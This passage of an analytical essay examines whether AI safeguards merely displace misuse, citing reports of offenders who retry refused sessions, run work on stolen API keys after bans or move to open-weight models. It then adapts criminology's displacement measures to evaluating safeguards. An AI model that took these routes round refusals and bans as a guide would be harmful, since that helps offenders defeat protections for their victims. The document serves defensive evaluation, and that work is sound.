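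Some users also lose skill or convenience when they switch. An agent may have had access to its user's email, contacts and payment accounts for months, and the user would have to set up that access again for a replacement. This matters more for an agent that has to act through those accounts than for one that only writes text. A scammer who goes back to working by hand may also do worse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging than those in traditional scams and less obviously written by a non-native speaker.

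The capability an attacker loses by switching to an open-weight model is shrinking, at least for cyberattacks. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026. The model did about as well on structured security tasks as leading closed models released one or two months earlier, though it was worse at finding and exploiting weaknesses. An attacker who needed help only with routine steps would have lost very little by switching to it.

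### Evidence of switching between models

To prove that a safeguard displaced a user, an investigator would have to identify someone whom one provider had blocked and then find that person doing the same task elsewhere. Published reports rarely do this, and most show only that offenders use several models.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that offenders were increasingly using more than one AI tool. One influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed to be intended for another company's video model. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for help with phishing and planned to run part of the work on the Chinese model DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). These users may have picked each tool because it suited the task, rather than because a safeguard blocked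 them elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes much the same pattern, in which offenders use different models at different points in an operation.

Two details in the 2025 reports come closer to showing displacement. The Russian operation had returned after an earlier OpenAI ban. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified one of the offenders, who therefore probably had a second provider available when the first one acted. Neither detail shows whether the offender used one service more after losing the other.

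A refusal may make little difference to an organisation with plenty of staff. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and that ChatGPT refused. The same user had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, which OpenAI considered large, sustained and well resourced. People who could run those operations could presumably plan a smear campaign without ChatGPT.

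There is more evidence of offenders moving between accounts. Anthropic found that criminals who broke into companies stole API keys, which are codes that let software use an AI model and bill a customer for it. The criminals then moved their own work onto the stolen keys. One activist hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Banning an offender's own account does little good if the offender can use somebody else's.

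However, people may steal a key for reasons other than avoiding a ban, such as selling it or using the model without paying. Buying access from criminals is risky too. One group sold what it called cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. If buyers learn to expect this, some will decide that finding another supplier isn't worth the trouble.

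The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has described attackers using substitutes on a larger scale. Its November blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers combined automated tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted in CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). A blocked attacker would therefore have alternatives, but this doesn't show that blocking led anyone to use them, since price alone is reason enough to choose a cheap model.

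Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, gave more direct evidence of how attackers respond to a refusal. He told a conference that many attackers were using older open models with weak safeguards, and that when a model refused, they could start a new session and try again. CyberScoop's report of the remark gives no figures, but it suggests that some attackers who are refused don't need to switch to another model.

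Switching to another model doesn't get an attacker past the victim's own defences, because a firm that closes an old weakness is protected against every model that would have exploited it. The NCSC said that the AI-driven attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attacks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though future tools may be quieter.

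Offenders may also move between one company's products. All the cyberattacks in Anthropic's September report used its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and the company found no malicious activity of this kind on its Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic says these newer models have strong safeguards against harmful cyber tasks. Attackers may have avoided the models because of those safeguards, but they may also have lacked access, found the models too expensive or used them undetected. Anthropic has records for all these products, so it could investigate whether attackers moved between them.

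No provider can monitor misuse of a rival's products. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary from the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that skilled attackers may choose open-weight models or other providers specifically to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. If so, a provider's reports will over-represent offenders who are careless or had no reason to switch.

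### Grading three safeguards

Switching matters less if the substitute does less harm. A rough test is to multiply the share of offenders who switch by the harm of the substitute relative to the original offence. The safeguard reduces harm if the result is below one. If 60% switch to something half as harmful, the result is 0.3, so harm falls by 70%. If 30% switch to something four times as harmful, the result is 1.2, so harm rises by 20%.

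The table grades one safeguard from each of the stalking, theft and intimidation scripts. The grades are judgements based on the scripts, because nobody appears to have measured switching for any of the three.

| Safeguard | Likely displacement | Likely substitute | Is the substitute less harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalking: the agent won't contact someone who has blocked its user | High | Messages written by hand, or a visit | Messages yes, a visit no |
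| Theft: the user confirms each purchase | Medium, or high while few services require it | Agents without the check, or ordinary scams | Often, because the thief has to deceive a person |
| Intimidation: the provider refuses to make sexual images of real people | High for determined offenders, low for casual ones | An open-weight image model, or a threat in words | Not if the offender gets the image elsewhere |

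A stalker doesn't need an agent to send a message, so many will continue by hand. They'll probably send fewer messages and write fewer plausible new appeals, which would help the victim. But a stalker who can't get through online may turn up at the victim's home. Some would have done so anyway, but even a small increase in visits could outweigh a large fall in messages. Anyone evaluating this safeguard should therefore also ask victims about visits and phone calls.

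Purchase confirmation has the best prospects of the three. It forces a thief to fool the user as well as the agent, which takes more work for each victim. How much theft moves elsewhere will depend on how many shopping agents require confirmation, just as it depended on how many cars had immobilisers. Once nearly all agents require it, thieves may have to return to frauds that banks already know how to investigate.

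If an ordinary app refuses to make sexual images, it may stop many teenagers who would have made one of a classmate in two minutes, but it will stop few people who are prepared to install an open-weight model. An image made with that model does the same harm as one made with the app. An offender who can't make an image may break into the victim's accounts to look for a real one, which is worse. The refusal is still worth having, but victims also need quick removal of images made elsewhere.

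### The weighted displacement quotient

After introducing a safeguard, a provider can compare the displacement it predicted with what happened. Criminologists have a simple measure of displacement, the weighted displacement quotient. It compares the change in nearby crime with the change in crime where the intervention was applied, after adjusting both for the general trend.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix D* illustrates how to measure displacement with a project in a poor neighbourhood of mostly rented homes in Lancashire, England. Police and others enforced housing rules, improved lighting and fencing, and worked with young people. Analysts counted crimes in the neighbourhood, a surrounding buffer area where crime might have moved, and a separate control area.

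| Area | Crimes before | Crimes after |
|---|---|---|
| Target neighbourhood | 207 | 110 |
| Buffer area | 178 | 157 |
| Control area | 308 | 318 |

First divide each count by the control area's count for the same period. The target neighbourhood goes from 207/308 = 0.672 to 110/318 = 0.346, a fall of 0.326. The buffer goes from 178/308 = 0.578 to 157/318 = 0.494, a fall of 0.084. The quotient is the buffer's change divided by the target's:

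0.084 / 0.326 = 0.26

When crime has fallen in the target area, a positive quotient means it also fell in the buffer, which suggests diffusion of benefits. A negative quotient suggests displacement, and one below −1 means more crime moved to the buffer than the project prevented in the target. With a quotient of 0.26, the buffer improved about a quarter as much as the target.

The police guide gives 0.411 for this calculation, but its own counts and the formula in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix B* give 0.26. The guide's conclusion still holds, because both numbers lie between zero and one. But anyone who used 0.411 to compare Lancashire with another project would considerably overestimate how far Lancashire's benefits spread.

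The guide also estimates how many crimes the project prevented. Crime in the control area rose by about 3%, so without the project the target area would have had about 214 crimes and the buffer about 184. The actual numbers were 110 and 157, so the estimate is about 131 crimes prevented, 104 of them in the target area.

The quotient comes without a margin of error, so it can't show whether a change in the buffer was more than chance. It is also unstable when the project had little effect. If the target's adjusted fall were only 0.01 and the buffer rose by 0.03, the quotient would be −3, which looks alarming but could come from a handful of crimes.

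### Adding a margin of error

Wheeler and Ratcliffe (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, replaced the division with subtraction. Their measure needs a fourth count, from a control for the buffer area. The weighted displacement difference (WDD) is:

WDD = (change in target − change in its control) + (change in buffer − change in its control)

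A negative WDD means that crime fell overall, including any displacement or diffusion in the buffer. The Lancashire project had no control for its buffer, so Wheeler and Ratcliffe invented one in which crime fell from 150 to 140. Crime in the target fell by 97 while crime in its control rose by 10, a relative fall of 107. Crime in the buffer fell by 21 while crime in its invented control fell by 10, a relative fall of 11. Together the relative falls total 118, so the WDD is −118.

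The next step is to work out how far that number could vary by chance. Wheeler and Ratcliffe assume that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events happening at a steady average rate. In that distribution the variance, a measure of how much the count tends to vary, equals the average. The analyst can therefore use each count as an estimate of its own variance and add up all eight:

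207 + 110 + 308 + 318 + 178 + 157 + 150 + 140 = 1,568

The standard error is the square root of that total, about 40. Dividing −118 by this gives a z score of −2.98. If the project had no effect, a score beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur only about 5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from −196 to −40, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the control is invented, so the result is only an illustration.

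### A provider's example

The same method works for software if the analyst can find suitable comparisons. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* notes that the "area" where crime might move can be a transport system or a group of shops. Under its criteria, offenders must have a logical reason to go to the chosen area, which should be similar in size to the protected area and unaffected by other changes.

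Suppose a provider adds a safeguard against invoice fraud to its business agent in Britain. Blocked users may switch to its general assistant, so the provider counts flagged tasks on both products. It changes nothing in Canada and uses the same two products there as controls. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| Product | Flagged tasks before | Flagged tasks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business agent, Britain (protected) | 200 | 120 | −80 |
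| Business agent, Canada (control) | 210 | 205 | −5 |
| General assistant, Britain (where users may switch) | 90 | 120 | +30 |
| General assistant, Canada (control) | 95 | 97 | +2 |

On the protected product alone, the relative fall is 80 − 5 = 75 tasks. The four counts add up to 735, so the standard error is √735 = 27.1 and z is −2.77. Wheeler and Ratcliffe suggest treating a score below −2.3 as strong evidence of a reduction, so a provider that looked only at this product would conclude that the safeguard had worked.

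But flagged tasks on the general assistant rose by 28 more than in Canada. Including them reduces the fall from 75 tasks to 47. The eight counts add up to 1,137, so the standard error is 33.7 and z is −1.39. By the same guidelines, this is only weak evidence, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 113 to a rise of 19.

The result doesn't prove displacement either. The rise of 28 on the general assistant has a z score of 1.40, and its interval runs from a fall of 11 to a rise of 67. The safeguard may have caused no displacement, or displacement may have cancelled most of the gain. The provider should publish the result for each product and for the total, so readers can see how uncertain both are.

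Collecting data for longer would help. If the provider watched for four times as long and every count quadrupled, the fall would be 188 tasks and z would be −2.79. Choosing a larger comparison product would make a change harder to detect. If the general assistant and its control each had about 20,000 flagged tasks in both periods, a rise of 28 would be far too small to detect because the standard error would be more than 280.

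The target and control counts also need to change by similar numbers when there is no safeguard. Wheeler and Ratcliffe give the example of a target that falls from 100 crimes to 90 and a control that falls from 10 to nine. Both fell by 10%, but the WDD wrongly indicates that the measure prevented nine crimes. This is a particular risk with AI products because use can grow quickly and at different rates in different countries. The provider should check whether the British and Canadian counts rose and fell by similar amounts in earlier months.

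Finally, the total counts every task as equally harmful. If a task on the general assistant did twice as much damage as one on the business agent, the 28 extra tasks would cancel 56 of the 75, leaving a gain of 19. At about 2.7 times the damage, they would cancel all 75.

### Rare offences and unreliable flags

The worst offences are usually too rare for this test. With an average of five crimes in each of the four areas, the standard error is √40 = 6.3, so the fall would have to exceed 12 to be statistically significant, but the protected area had only about five crimes to prevent. A provider that counts credible threats to kill may face this problem for years. It can pool counts from several products or over a longer period, but it shouldn't treat a non-significant result as proof that the safeguard failed.

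Flags also tend to come in batches, which breaks the Poisson assumption. One fraudster might generate ten flagged tasks in an afternoon. If all the flags in the example came in batches of ten, the true standard error would be about three times as large, and the z score for the protected product would shrink from −2.77 to about −0.9. Counting each person once would largely solve this, but it's difficult when people have several accounts.

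A bigger problem is that flags are an unreliable measure of crime. If nine flags in ten were mistaken, the 200 flagged tasks would include only 20 real attempts at fraud, and most of the fall might come from honest users whom the safeguard had annoyed. The count would also fall if fraudsters found wording that the detector missed. It can overstate fraud too, since someone who tries six versions of a refused request may produce six flags instead of one.

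Published totals have the same weakness. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for misuse related to cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and investigators had found those accounts, so a larger number the following year could mean more misuse or better detection.

To reduce these errors, the provider should run the same version of the detector over both periods, even if a better one is available by the end. Reviewers should then read a random sample of flagged and unflagged tasks without knowing which period each came from. The flagged sample shows how many flags were correct, and the unflagged sample gives some idea of what the detector missed, although rare offences would need a very large sample.

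### Users who leave for a rival

Even perfect flags would miss people who left for another company or an open-weight model. But the provider in the example can work out how much unseen displacement would cancel its gain. The original fall was 75 tasks, which drops to 47 after subtracting those that moved to its own general assistant. If at least 47 tasks, or 63% of the original fall, moved to models the provider can't see, the safeguard prevented nothing. That much displacement is quite possible for experienced fraudsters and less likely for beginners.

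Providers could pool their counts without exchanging users' conversations. An independent body could then match the dates of new safeguards to changes in other companies' counts. This would reveal movement between participating companies, but not movement to models running on people's own computers.

It is often better to count offences at a scene that every offender has to pass through. In invoice fraud, the money has to reach a bank account whichever model prepared the invoice. If British banks reported fewer invoice frauds after the safeguard than banks in a comparable country, that would be better evidence than any number of flags. But one provider's safeguard may affect too small a share of frauds to show up in national figures. Banks could narrow the count by recording whether an invoice seemed to involve AI, though they would often be guessing.

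### Staged rollouts

A provider can get a better comparison by introducing the safeguard in stages and choosing at random which accounts get it first. Apart from chance differences, the two groups should then differ only in whether they have the safeguard. Providers often release new features gradually anyway, so this needn't delay protection for long.

Random selection doesn't stop users from moving between the groups. Suppose there are 100 fraudulent tasks in each half of the accounts. The safeguard blocks 40 in the protected half, and 20 of those reappear in unprotected accounts. Total fraud has fallen by 10%, from 200 tasks to 180. But the provider would count 60 tasks in the protected accounts and 120 in the unprotected ones, and might conclude that the safeguard cuts fraud by 50%.

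One solution is to vary the share of protected accounts between countries. The provider could protect 20% of accounts in some countries and 80% in others, again chosen at random. If fraudsters move to unprotected accounts, the average number of fraudulent tasks per unprotected account should be higher in the 80% countries than in the 20% countries. The provider would need enough countries to distinguish this effect from ordinary national differences.

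Displacement measured during a partial rollout can also overstate what will remain once every account is covered. Fraudsters can look for accounts that still lack the safeguard, much as car thieves turned to older cars without immobilisers. Full coverage removes that option, but fraudsters can still switch to rival models, so the provider should keep measuring after the rollout ends. It shouldn't withhold a safeguard against threats to life just to get a cleaner comparison.
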